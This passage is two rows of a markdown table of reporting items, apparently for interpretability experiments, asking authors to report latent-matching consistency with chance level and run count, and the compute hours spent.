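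| Consistency | PW-MCC or the share of matched latents, with its chance level and the number of runs |
| Compute | Hours spent on training, tuning and evaluation |
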